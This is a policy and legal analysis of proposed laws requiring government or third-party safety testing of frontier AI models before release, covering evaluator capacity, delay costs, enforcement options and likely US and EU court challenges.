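OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026) proposes a federal law that would require the most capable models to undergo testing by CAISI, the US government's testing center, before their public release. CAISI could only recommend changes. The developer would publish the findings and its response, and would decide whether to release the model. If CAISI missed a statutory deadline because it lacked staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty.

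Fatima Faisal Khan (2026) of the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, annotated the proposal in a markup with the same title. She thinks that publication combined with liability for severe harm is workable for most of the framework but weakest for catastrophes, since a lawsuit cannot undo one.

Her main criticism is that developers get automatic permission to release a model if CAISI misses the deadline for evaluating it. If CAISI could finish 19 evaluations a year and developers submitted 30 models, at least 11 would be released legally without a finished test. Developers can also add to CAISI's workload by releasing more versions.

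A government could use the same rule to weaken testing just by freezing hiring, without asking the legislature to change the law. CAISI is already small. According to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), the center, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. In November it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Khan estimates that a draft House bill implied funding of about $100 million a year. She expects even that to be tight, because the center would have to compete with AI companies for staff and build classified computing facilities.

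OpenAI anticipated part of this problem. It wants Congress to fund CAISI properly and to make testing mandatory only once the center has enough expertise and capacity. But the center could later become understaffed, and the deadline would still apply. Khan suggests giving a late evaluator a time-limited extension instead of letting the release go ahead automatically.

### A queue for three teams

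Suppose a country has three qualified teams, each evaluation takes one team eight weeks, and developers release 12 models a year. Each team can complete 52 ÷ 8 = 6.5 evaluations a year, so the three can complete about 19, which is more than enough on average.

However, releases often come close together because developers respond to one another. If four models arrive on the same day, the teams finish testing three of them at the end of week 8, and one team then tests the fourth, finishing in week 16. The rule determines what happens to that fourth model.

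| Rule | Fourth model can be released after | Testing done by then |
|---|---|---|
| Default release after 8 weeks | Week 8 | None |
| Default release after 8 weeks, with one 4-week extension | Week 12 | Half |
| Hard stop until the test is finished | Week 16 | All |

Under the eight-week default, the developer can release the model just as the evaluator becomes free to test it. A developer that expected a bad result would have good reason to submit its model during a busy month. The hard stop prevents this, but the fourth developer falls eight weeks behind its competitors through no fault of its own.

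Such clashes would be fairly common. If the 12 models arrived at random times through the year, about 36% would find all three teams busy, and under a hard stop those models would wait nearly four weeks on average. With a fourth team, about 13% would have to wait. The four teams would be idle a little over half the time, but they could use that time to develop new tests, which the field needs anyway.

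The regulator can also spread the delay across all four models. If the three teams could divide their staff evenly among the models without losing efficiency, they would finish all four in just under 11 weeks, though real teams would lose some time switching between models. Alternatively, the regulator can test the models in order of risk, leaving the one that looks least dangerous in a screening test until last.

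The best rule is probably to make a release wait for the test, but only for a fixed period. The regulator could extend the period once, by four weeks, if it gave reasons. If the evaluator still had not finished, the developer could release the model to a restricted group of customers while testing continued. This would keep an untested model from the general public without making the developer wait indefinitely for any release. Time during which the developer failed to provide the access the law required should not count toward the period.

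### How many evaluators exist

Three teams may be a reasonable guess for some specialties. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people evaluated the safety of frontier AI full time, in a handful of non-profits and government institutes. The UK's AISI had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), which represents leading developers, also described outside assessment as a young field with few organisations.

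*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards to the organisations that ran them. Developers ran 68% themselves. Others ran about 166, or roughly two per card, and the same outside evaluators repeatedly tested models for different developers. Some received money from the developers whose models they helped to test. The count leaves out evaluations that no system card mentions, so it probably understates outside testing somewhat.

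Supporters of the FRONTIER Act expect demand to create more assessors. King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, argues that licensing would attract former developer staff, insurance specialists and experts from government institutes. He adds that no developer wants an assessor known for being slow. That preference would shorten the queue, but it would also reward assessors for cutting tests short. King relies on the threat of losing a license to prevent shoddy work.

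Khan asks whether a private market is necessary. Governments usually turn to private assessors when there is too much work for officials, and there are only about five frontier developers. A government team could be quicker to set up and would not depend on fees from the companies it tests. But the workload depends more on the number of models than the number of companies. Five developers that each released four models a year would submit 20, slightly more than the three teams could handle. Khan accepts that a mixed system would be reasonable if the volume grew.

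### Cost and delay

The tests themselves are cheap for a large developer. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI used 700,000 hours of GPU time (computing on specialised AI chips) to look for weaknesses in GPT-5.6. At an assumed price of $3 an hour, an outside test of the same size would cost $2.1 million in GPU time, which a company with billions of dollars in revenue can afford.

Delay could cost far more. If a new model would earn $50 million a week, an eight-week wait would postpone $400 million in sales. *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington* (Carvao, 2026) quotes Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, warning that innovation would "move at the speed of Washington, not Silicon Valley." IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, wanted reviews to take "a few days or a few weeks."

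Much of an outside test can overlap with work the developer would do anyway. When OpenAI began its limited preview of GPT-5.6, it planned two more weeks of human attempts to break the model's safeguards before the full launch. An evaluator working during those two weeks would not have delayed the launch. The law delays a release only by the time an outside test runs past the developer's own schedule.

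The delay also does not build up from one model to the next. If every release waits an extra four weeks and developers keep training new models in the meantime, each model reaches the public four weeks later than it otherwise would. A company that needs the revenue from one model to pay for the next would suffer more.

A limited release during the test would reduce the loss further, as it did for GPT-5.6. The US government approved the first customers for that model, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that this was "not our preferred long term model", according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). A statute could partly address that complaint by letting the developer choose customers under published criteria. A limited release would still be risky because customers would get the model before testing is finished.

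### New entrants and foreign rivals

Khan compares mandatory evaluation to a tollbooth that a start-up reaches just as it tries to join the leading developers. A $600,000 evaluation costs 0.006% of annual revenue for a company with $10 billion in sales and 6% for one with $10 million. A long queue also hurts the smaller company more, because it may have no other product to sell while it waits.

Size thresholds protect most start-ups, but they also exempt a small company with a dangerous model. It would be better to cover that company and charge it less. A levy based on revenue could pay for all evaluations, and the regulator could reserve some capacity for developers submitting their first model. Incumbents would still have an advantage, since their staff already know what evaluators ask for.

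President Trump postponed signing the June order, which set up the White House's voluntary scheme, because of concerns that a similar policy could weaken America's technological lead over foreign competitors, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump signs an executive order to vet top AI models* (2026).

A law can apply the same waiting period to every developer that sells in the country, wherever it is based. Foreign companies would then gain no advantage in that market, although they could still release sooner elsewhere. The law would have little effect on a foreign developer that published its model's weights for anyone to download. If that model were nearly as capable as the best American ones, holding back the American models would provide less protection and put their developers at a greater disadvantage. The objection is therefore strongest when foreign rivals are only weeks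 behind, and much weaker when they are a year behind.

Unpredictable intervention also drives away foreign customers. After the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June, the French politician Bruno Retailleau wrote that a nation that depends on others' technology could be "unplugged overnight", according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*. A published timetable with known grounds for suspension would probably worry those customers less.

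### Political misuse of a veto

The export control order behind that withdrawal is the best evidence that officials might misuse a power to stop a model. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called the step unprecedented. The order covered foreign nationals everywhere, including those employed by Anthropic, and the company switched the models off for all customers.

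Anthropic said the government was worried about a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and that other models on the market posed similar risks. The Commerce Department ended the restriction on 30 June (Digital Policy Alert, *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026). Outsiders could not check whether the model had become safer or the company had become more cooperative. The government may have had a good security reason, but Just Security described a climate of suspicion that senior officials were picking favorites.

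This episode is also a reason to write a suspension power into law. The government stopped two models without an AI statute, so leaving a veto out of a new law would not have protected Anthropic. Informal pressure is even harder to challenge. When the administration dropped its restrictions on GPT-5.6 in July, a White House official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that "no such permission is required or granted", so OpenAI had no formal decision to appeal.

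Anthropic's framework proposes that an agency treat models of equal capability alike and that developers get fast judicial review. The statute should also require the agency to give its reasons in writing, and make the statute's own procedure the only way to suspend a model for the risks it covers. Otherwise, officials could avoid these safeguards by going back to export controls.

Officials can also abuse their power by being too lenient. CAISI's staff have recently had to report informally to a White House office, and the Associated Press reported that some critics feared the center might soften its findings to please the industry. Sending each full report to a second public body, such as an inspector general, would make softened findings harder to hide.

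A hard stop creates another opportunity for abuse, because an agency could punish a developer by never assigning it an evaluator. The limit on extensions would help, and so would giving the developer a right to ask a court to order the evaluation to begin.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, distrusts even the licensing of auditors. Its paper *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* praises the voluntary commitments that developers signed in September for letting companies choose auditors without government approval. But it complains that they do not specify when, how or on what grounds the government may intervene. A statute could specify this and still let companies choose their auditors.

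### When a developer refuses or obstructs

Anthropic's framework would treat an evaluation as deficient if the evaluator had too little time or access. The rule is useful because developers are more likely to obstruct a test than to refuse it outright. They can answer questions slowly, supply an unstable connection or send thousands of irrelevant documents. An evaluator should be able to certify that a developer has obstructed a test, and the regulator should decide within two working days whether to pause the deadline.

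*Daily fines* deter a developer from refusing only if it expects to pay more in fines than it would earn by refusing. Suppose releasing a model 30 days early would bring in an extra $300 million, and the developer thinks it has an even chance of overturning the fine in court. The fine must then exceed $600 million, or $20 million a day, to remove the incentive to refuse. The maximum fine for refusing an assessor under the FRONTIER Act is $1 million a day. Anthropic proposes penalties that rise with repeated violations and with global revenue, which would make the largest companies take them more seriously. But even a large fine does not get the model tested, and a start-up with no revenue may be unable to pay it.

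*A presumption against the developer* requires no payment. If a developer refused a test of whether its model can help with biological weapons, the law would presume that it can and require the strictest safeguards. This suits a refusal because the developer holds the evidence and can rebut the presumption by allowing the test. But a developer that already planned to use those safeguards would lose nothing, and it might prefer the presumption to a detailed report that future plaintiffs could use. The law could also treat a harmless model as dangerous because its developer refused the test over a real security concern about the evaluator. Such a developer should be able to ask for a different evaluator before the presumption takes effect.

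*A court order* can require access directly, and managers who disobey it risk punishment for contempt, but it can't make the company's engineers forthcoming. It can also be slow, because a developer can dispute the scope of a request for weeks and a judge may not know whether a test really needs the model's activations. The statute should therefore bar the release while the case is pending and set a date for the hearing, perhaps within ten days.

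*A ban on release* penalizes delay without anyone having to calculate a fine. One version of Anthropic's framework would bar a developer from deploying any further covered models until it had corrected the violation. If the developer had already released the current model, that model would stay on sale, except in extreme cases where the agency could seek to restrict its use. A drafter who wants to prevent that should make the ban cover the model in dispute from the day the developer gives notice. For a model in internal use, the equivalent is an order to stop using it until the evaluator has access. The regulator would need the developer's computing records to check compliance.

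## Whether compelled access would survive in court

A developer ordered to admit evaluators may well ask a judge to block the law, since even a temporary injunction could last longer than the wait before release. No court in the United States or the EU appears to have ruled on a law that compels access to an unreleased AI model. The holdings below are existing law unless otherwise noted, but how they would apply to frontier models is a prediction.

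### Trade secrets handed over for permission to sell

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court applied this rule to trade secrets. Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million producing health, safety and environmental data, which it had to submit to the Environmental Protection Agency to register its pesticides. Congress let the agency use the data to assess competitors' products and disclose much of it to the public.

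The Court held that trade secrets count as property if state law treats them that way. Whether the government had taken Monsanto's trade secrets depended on what protection the law guaranteed when the company handed them over.

| Date of submission | Promise in the law at the time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 1972 | None | No taking |
| 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978 | Secrecy for data designated as trade secrets | A taking if the agency broke the promise and Monsanto was not compensated |
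| After 30 September 1978 | Limited protection, with the exceptions spelled out | No taking |

In the last period Monsanto knew the terms and chose to submit its data anyway. The Court wrote that a voluntary submission in exchange for the advantages of registration "can hardly be called a taking", as long as the conditions are rationally related to a legitimate government interest.

A law that made testing a condition of release would put developers in a similar position. Model weights and training methods are almost certainly trade secrets, but a company that starts training after the law passes knows what it will have to show evaluators. A company that is partway through training when the law passes has a stronger claim. Monsanto lost on its oldest data partly because the pesticide industry had long been the focus of public concern and regulation, and frontier AI has no such history. Drafters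 could reduce the risk of a successful challenge by requiring the deepest access only for models whose training begins after enactment.

The middle row shows the risk of promising secrecy. If a developer has given a government tester material under an express guarantee of confidentiality, a later statute should not let the agency publish it. The statute should also state from the start which findings will become public.

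Developers would cite *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) in response. The government had required raisin growers to set aside part of their crop, and argued that they had accepted this by choosing to sell raisins. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because selling produce is not a special benefit that the government grants. It distinguished *Monsanto* as a case about hazardous substances. A judge would therefore have to decide whether a frontier model is more like a hazardous product, such as a pesticide, or an ordinary one, such as raisins, and the answer is uncertain. A legislature can strengthen its case by recording the evidence of danger in the statute and requiring deep access only for models that a screening test has flagged.

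The fact that a product is hazardous does not justify every forced disclosure. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that made tobacco companies submit ingredient lists that the state could then publish. Publication would have destroyed the secret. Sharing a secret with an evaluator bound to confidentiality leaves most of its value intact, so the confidentiality rules help the law survive a court challenge as well as protecting the developer.

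Testing could continue even if the government lost a takings case. In *Monsanto*, the Court held that the trial judge should not have blocked the pesticide law, because the company could seek compensation from the federal government. An access statute could expressly guarantee compensation for any taking, which would make an injunction harder to get.

### Outsiders on the premises

A California regulation let union organisers enter farms to talk to workers for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that this was a taking regardless of its economic effect, because it took away the owners' right to keep the organisers off their land. The time limits affected only how much compensation was due.

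A statute that gave private evaluators desks inside a developer's offices would look uncomfortably similar to the physical invasion the Court considered. Remote testing is legally safer because nobody enters the building, and the Court's reasoning does not clearly extend to queries sent to a server. A developer could argue that running tests on its computers occupies them, but accepting that argument would be a new step for the courts.

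The ruling makes an important exception for access that the government requires as a condition of receiving a benefit. The Court said that health and safety inspections will generally not be takings for this reason. Its examples of benefits, quoted in Notice & Comment, a blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, are "a permit, license, or registration". The condition must have an "essential nexus" to the government's purpose and be roughly proportional to the impact of what the owner wants to do. In *Sheetz v. El Dorado*, a case about building permits, the U.S. Supreme Court (2024) explained that the nexus requirement stops governments from using permits to extort property for unrelated ends. The Court also held that conditions imposed by a legislature are subject to the same limits, so writing the access terms into the statute would not avoid them.

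Applied to an AI law, the nexus test would probably allow evaluators to access a model's reasoning to look for deception. A demand for customer lists would be harder to justify. Proportionality is a reason to give evaluators an interface where that is enough, and the weights only where an evaluation cannot be done without them.

Lawyers disagree about whether the exception covers private inspectors. Michael Harper, a law professor, suggested in The Regulatory Review's *Applying the Takings Clause to Regulatory Access* (2021) that the Court may have meant to separate public officials from private parties with a role in a regulatory scheme. If so, private evaluators would fall outside the exception. *Safety, Health, and Union Access in Cedar Point Nursery* (2022) reads the exception more broadly, to cover access that averts a risk to the public. The Court stressed that the union rule was not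 germane to "any risk posed to the public", whereas an AI testing law would be germane to such a risk. Having a regulator appoint and direct the evaluators would help the law's case under both readings.

Even the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which supported the growers, told the Court that admitting government inspectors is often a reasonable condition of a licence. But when the federal workplace safety agency, OSHA, issued a new rule on who may join its inspections, the Chamber argued in its *Motion for Summary Judgement* that Congress had not authorised such third-party access. An AI statute should therefore name private evaluators expressly, so that a regulator does not have to infer the power to bring them.

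Models that never leave the company pose the hardest property problem. Because the company never seeks permission to release them, the government has no obvious benefit to grant in exchange for access. Smith, in *Inspections, Exceptions, and Expectations*, points out that some existing inspections have the same weakness. Federal officials can enter any place that stores hazardous waste, whether or not the owner has a permit, and Smith thinks an owner might successfully challenge this after *Cedar Point*. He also notes that the four statutes the Court listed as safe cover pesticides, nuclear materials, pharmaceuticals and hydropower, all fields in which companies expect inspection.

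A legislature that wants evaluators to reach internal models could require a licence to train or operate any model above the compute threshold, and make access a condition of that licence. The exception for conditions on government benefits could then apply, though a developer would cite *Horne* and argue that using its own computers is not a government benefit. If the developer won, the government could still require access and pay compensation. Compensation for a month's use of six desks should be small, whereas a copy of the weights could be worth billions.

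### Inspection without prior review

The Fourth Amendment protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court voted 5–4 to strike down an ordinance that required hotel owners to show police their guest registers on demand. The Court held that owners must be able to have "a neutral decision-maker" review the demand before they face penalties for refusing (quoted in the ABA Journal's *4th Amendment is violated by law that says hotels must show guest*).

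The Fourth Amendment would probably apply to a private evaluator too. The amendment restricts only the government, but the Supreme Court has applied it to private companies that carry out tests under government rules, as it did in 1989 with drug tests of railway workers. An evaluator with a statutory power to demand a developer's internal records would be in much the same position. It is less clear whether sending queries to a model is a search at all.

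Closely regulated industries are an exception to the warrant requirement. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld unannounced inspections of car junkyards. Such inspections are allowed only if the government has a substantial interest, the inspections are necessary to the regulatory scheme, and the law limits inspectors' discretion enough to substitute for a warrant. Car junkyards were a fairly new business, but the Court treated them as a branch of the older trade in scrap and second-hand goods, which New York had long regulated.

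AI developers have no comparable history of close regulation. In *Patel*, the Court noted that it had recognised only four closely regulated industries: liquor, firearms, mining and car junkyards. It refused to add hotels because they do not pose "a clear and significant risk to the public welfare", as the Los Angeles Times reported in *High court strikes down L.A. law on motel, hotel registry inspections* (2015). There is a stronger case that frontier AI poses such a risk. But according to Little, in *An "opportunity for precompliance review" is constitutionally required*, the decision appears to narrow the exception for these industries generally, and a drafter would be unwise to rely on it.

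The purpose of the inspection also matters. In a December ruling, the Ninth Circuit (2025), the federal appeals court that covers California, distinguished the main purpose of a local inspection ordinance, public health and safety, from a general interest in crime control. The court assumed for the sake of argument that the city had to meet the standard in *Burger* and *Patel*, and concluded that the city had met it. An AI law should likewise state a safety purpose and not serve mainly to collect evidence for prosecutions.

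Letting developers seek review of an access order before they must comply would add little burden. A 2025 appeals court opinion reproduced by Hall Approved describes a city housing code under which a landlord can refuse entry until the inspector gets an administrative warrant. Inspectors can enter without a warrant only in an emergency such as a fire or flood. An AI law could let a developer challenge an access order before an administrative judge within two days and require the judge to rule within five. Fines would start only after the ruling.

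The release would still have to wait for the review to end, because otherwise the developer could use the review to delay testing until the model was out. A developer might call that wait itself a penalty, which is another reason to keep the review short. *Patel* offers some support for preserving the evidence in the meantime, since the Court said that police who suspected tampering could guard a hotel's register until the hearing. The equivalent for a model would be an order to keep the current version and its logs unchanged.

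### Whether giving access is speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech, including speech by companies. Courts are most lenient towards laws that require businesses to state plain facts about what they sell. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), such a law survives if it is reasonably related to a legitimate interest, such as preventing deception, and is not unduly burdensome. Laws that compel opinions face a much stricter test.

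Letting someone test a model may not count as speech. In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), law schools objected to a statute that made them give military recruiters the same access as other employers or lose federal funding. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the statute because admitting recruiters was conduct and did not make the schools express anything. A developer that gives an evaluator access to a model is similarly hosting someone else's activity. *FAIR* is the best available precedent for compelled access, though a developer could argue that prompting a model forces it to produce expression.

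Other duties in an access law are closer to speech. The law might require a developer to hand over its test results, which compels it to convey facts, or to publish its reasons for rejecting an evaluator's findings, which compels it to state a view. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit found parts of a California law probably unconstitutional because they made social media companies report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech and misinformation. A developer could argue that a duty to explain publicly why it considers a model's risk acceptable is similar.

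A drafter can limit the problem by asking developers for facts and leaving opinions to the evaluator. The developer would state what it had changed since the test and send any explanation to the regulator, and the evaluator would publish its own conclusions.

Delaying a release raises a different speech problem. If publishing a model's weights is protected expression, making a developer wait for official permission could be a prior restraint, which courts view with deep suspicion. A federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that computer source code is protected because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It is debatable whether weights are comparable to source code, since they are long lists of numbers that few people can read. The Supreme Court has not decided whether weights are protected.

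The risk that a court would treat the release rule as a restraint on speech is greatest for models whose weights anyone can download, and smaller for a paid service running on the developer's servers. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court required a short fixed period for the decision, prompt judicial review and a burden of proof on the censor. An AI law with those three features would be easier to defend if a court took that view.

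### xAI's challenge to California's training-data law

The closest current lawsuit concerns mandatory publication rather than testing. California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI systems available to Californians to post a high-level summary of their training data. Elon Musk's company xAI, now called SpaceXAI, sued three days before the law took effect. In its motion, xAI called the law a "trade secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*.

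xAI claims that AB 2013 compels speech, takes its trade secrets without compensation and is unconstitutionally vague. On 5 March a federal judge, Jesus Bernal, refused to suspend enforcement, finding that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. Jones Walker's *When courts become the regulator* stresses that he did not rule the law constitutional.

PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* reports that xAI's property claim was too abstract because the company needed to show that the information it would have to disclose actually contained trade secrets. A challenge to a testing law might fail for the same reason if a developer sued before receiving an access order. An order to hand over a particular model's weights would make the claim concrete. However, the judge accepted that xAI had standing to sue before California tried to enforce the law against it,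 so a legislature should expect a lawsuit almost as soon as its law takes effect.

The appeal depends largely on how strictly courts should examine compelled disclosure. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* describes the three positions. xAI wants strict scrutiny, which few laws survive. Judge Bernal applied an intermediate test, under which the state needs a valid interest in the disclosure. California wants something closer to the lenient standard for factual commercial statements. Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer for an advocacy group supporting the state, said it was plausible that xAI "doesn't want government disclosure requirements for AI, period".

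The Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on 18 November 2026. The judges appeared sceptical of xAI's case and mentioned recent rulings upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change (Atkins, 2026, *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*). Judges' remarks at a hearing are weak evidence of how they will rule. The court had not published a decision as of 28 November (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*).

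A broad win for xAI would endanger the published safety frameworks required by SB 53 and the RAISE Act, as well as any public reporting attached to a testing law. It would do less harm to confidential testing, which *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* would still support. A win for California would offer only limited support for compelled testing, because posting a summary is a much smaller demand than giving evaluators access to a model.

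Nearly eleven months passed between the complaint and the appeal hearing, and AB 2013 stayed in force throughout because the judge refused an injunction. Since developers release several models in that time, the first ruling on an injunction may matter more for an access law than the final judgment.

### Private evaluators with public power

In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that let the larger coal producers, together with the miners, set hours and wages that bound everyone else in the industry. The Court objected to giving one group of private parties power over others whose interests might conflict with theirs. Four years later, in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins*, the Court upheld a revised scheme in which private boards proposed coal prices and a federal commission could approve, reject or change them.

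The Court confirmed this distinction in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). Challengers argued that a private company was in effect setting a tax when it calculated how much money a federal telephone subsidy fund needed. The Court disagreed, six to three, because the company only advises the Federal Communications Commission, which makes the decision.

An evaluator that tests a model and reports what it found is well within these limits. The legal risk arises when its report has automatic legal effects. If a statute barred a release until a private evaluator was satisfied, the evaluator would have a veto. A rule that delays release only until the evaluator finishes is easier to defend, but a slow evaluator could still block a product.

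An agency has to review a private body's decision early enough to prevent the harm a wrong decision would cause. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), the federal appeals court in Washington temporarily barred FINRA, a private body that polices stockbrokers, from expelling a firm before the Securities and Exchange Commission had reviewed the decision, because expulsion could destroy the firm's business before the review was complete. Appeals courts have disagreed about how much enforcement power Congress could give a private authority that regulates horse racing, so the limit on private enforcement power is not precise.

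A regulator should therefore issue the access order, set its scope, decide how to act on the report, and be able to end the wait at any time. Strict conflict-of-interest rules help legally as well as practically, because an evaluator that also worked for a rival developer would bring the case closer to *Carter Coal*.

These limits apply to Congress. State constitutions have their own rules on private delegation, and some state courts enforce them more strictly. Federal law could also preempt a state law.

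### Fundamental rights in EU law

The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects the freedom to conduct a business in Article 16 and property, including intellectual property, in Article 17. Under Article 52, a law may limit either right if it pursues a genuine public interest, respects the essence of the right and goes no further than necessary. The EU has no equivalent of the automatic rule in *Cedar Point*, so a court would weigh the burden of access against its purpose.

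*Sky Österreich* (2013) is an encouraging precedent. Sky had bought exclusive rights to show Europa League football in Austria. EU law required it to let the public broadcaster use short extracts in news programmes, and limited its compensation to the extra cost of providing access, which was zero. The Court of Justice upheld the rule. Sky could not rely on the right to property because it had bought the rights after the law was in place. The limit on its business was proportionate because the extracts had to be short and only news programmes could use them.

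Both points carry over fairly well to AI. A developer that trains a model after an access law takes effect would have a weaker property claim, much as in *Monsanto*, and narrow access for a stated safety purpose is easier to defend than general access. But short football clips are much less valuable than a model's weights, so the case does not show that a court would accept the deepest forms of access.

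EU courts have been less strict than American ones about requiring a judge's approval before an inspection. In *Deutsche Bahn v Commission* (2015), the Court of Justice accepted that the Commission could inspect a company's offices without that approval, because courts could fully review the inspection afterwards. It still annulled two later inspection decisions because the Commission had told its inspectors about a separate suspicion before the first visit, and they had found documents outside that visit's purpose. A regulator should therefore not order an evaluator to run one kind of test while informally asking it to look for something else. If the evaluator finds a different danger by chance, the regulator should issue a new order before the evaluator pursues it.

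Article 3(2) of the Trade Secrets Directive makes it lawful to acquire, use or disclose a trade secret to the extent that EU or national law requires or allows it. This exception would cover an evaluator acting within a statutory right, but an evaluator relying only on the voluntary code of practice would still need the developer's consent. Because the exception is only as wide as the access law, that law should set out separately what an evaluator may obtain, what it may do with it and what it may pass on.

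A developer can ask the EU courts to suspend an order while they consider its challenge. In 2023 the president of the General Court suspended Amazon's duty to publish a searchable archive of its advertising, because publication could reveal confidential information. The vice-president of the Court of Justice overturned the suspension six months later, giving more weight to the public interest in applying the law without delay. The result favours regulators, but a six-month suspension would outlast a model's entire testing period.

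EU law also restricts delegation to private bodies. In *Meroni* (1958), the Court of Justice held that a European authority could delegate clearly defined executive tasks to private bodies under its own supervision, but not broad discretionary powers. Experts appointed under Article 92 of the AI Act fit this rule because the Commission decides what they may test and what happens next. Giving a private evaluator the power to block a release would break the rule.

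### Two drafts compared

The *open-demand draft* might read: "Any qualified evaluator may demand a copy of a frontier model's weights, and the developer shall supply it within five days or pay a daily fine." The *supervised-testing draft* might read: "A developer shall not release a frontier model until an evaluator appointed by the regulator has completed the tests the regulator orders. The evaluator shall complete them on the developer's systems within 40 business days. The developer may have an order reviewed before any penalty applies."

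| Challenge | Open demand for weights | Supervised testing before release | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking of trade secrets | Serious: a copy leaves the developer's control and the developer gets nothing in return | Moderate: access is a condition of release and the secrets stay in place | Whether permission to release a model is a benefit, as in *Monsanto*, or an ordinary right, as in *Horne* |
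| Entry by outsiders | Low if the developer sends the copy | Low for remote tests, moderate for work on site | Whether the inspection exception covers private evaluators |
| Search | Serious: fines apply with no prior review | Low | Little, if the review comes before the fines |
| Speech | Low | Low for the testing, moderate for the wait | Whether weights are protected speech |
| Private delegation | Moderate: evaluators decide whom to target | Low: the regulator sets the scope and the consequences | How much private enforcement power courts will accept |
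| EU proportionality | Serious: every evaluator gets the deepest access, whatever its purpose | Moderate: each order must state a purpose and fit it | How much access a court would consider necessary |

In the United States, the open-demand draft is most vulnerable to a challenge under search law, because *Patel* ruled against fining a business for refusing a search before it has had a chance to have the demand reviewed. This flaw is also the easiest to fix, by adding a hearing. A hearing would not fix the property problem, since any number of evaluators could still demand copies of the model. An evaluator suing under this draft in a US federal court would also have to prove that it was itself injured. In the EU, a court could reasonably ask why access through an interface would not have been enough.

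The supervised-testing draft is much stronger, but its ban on release opens it to the prior-restraint argument that the open-demand draft avoids. It also does not cover models used only internally unless the legislature requires a licence to operate them, and that requirement has the least support in existing cases of any part of the scheme.

The wait for downloadable models, the licence for internal models and the developer's public response to findings might not survive in court. A drafter should therefore put each in its own section and add a clause keeping the rest of the law in force if a court strikes one down. If a court rejected the wait for downloadable models, evaluators could still test models that developers offer as a service. The section on internal models could also require the regulator to pay for access if a court finds that the licence condition is a taking.
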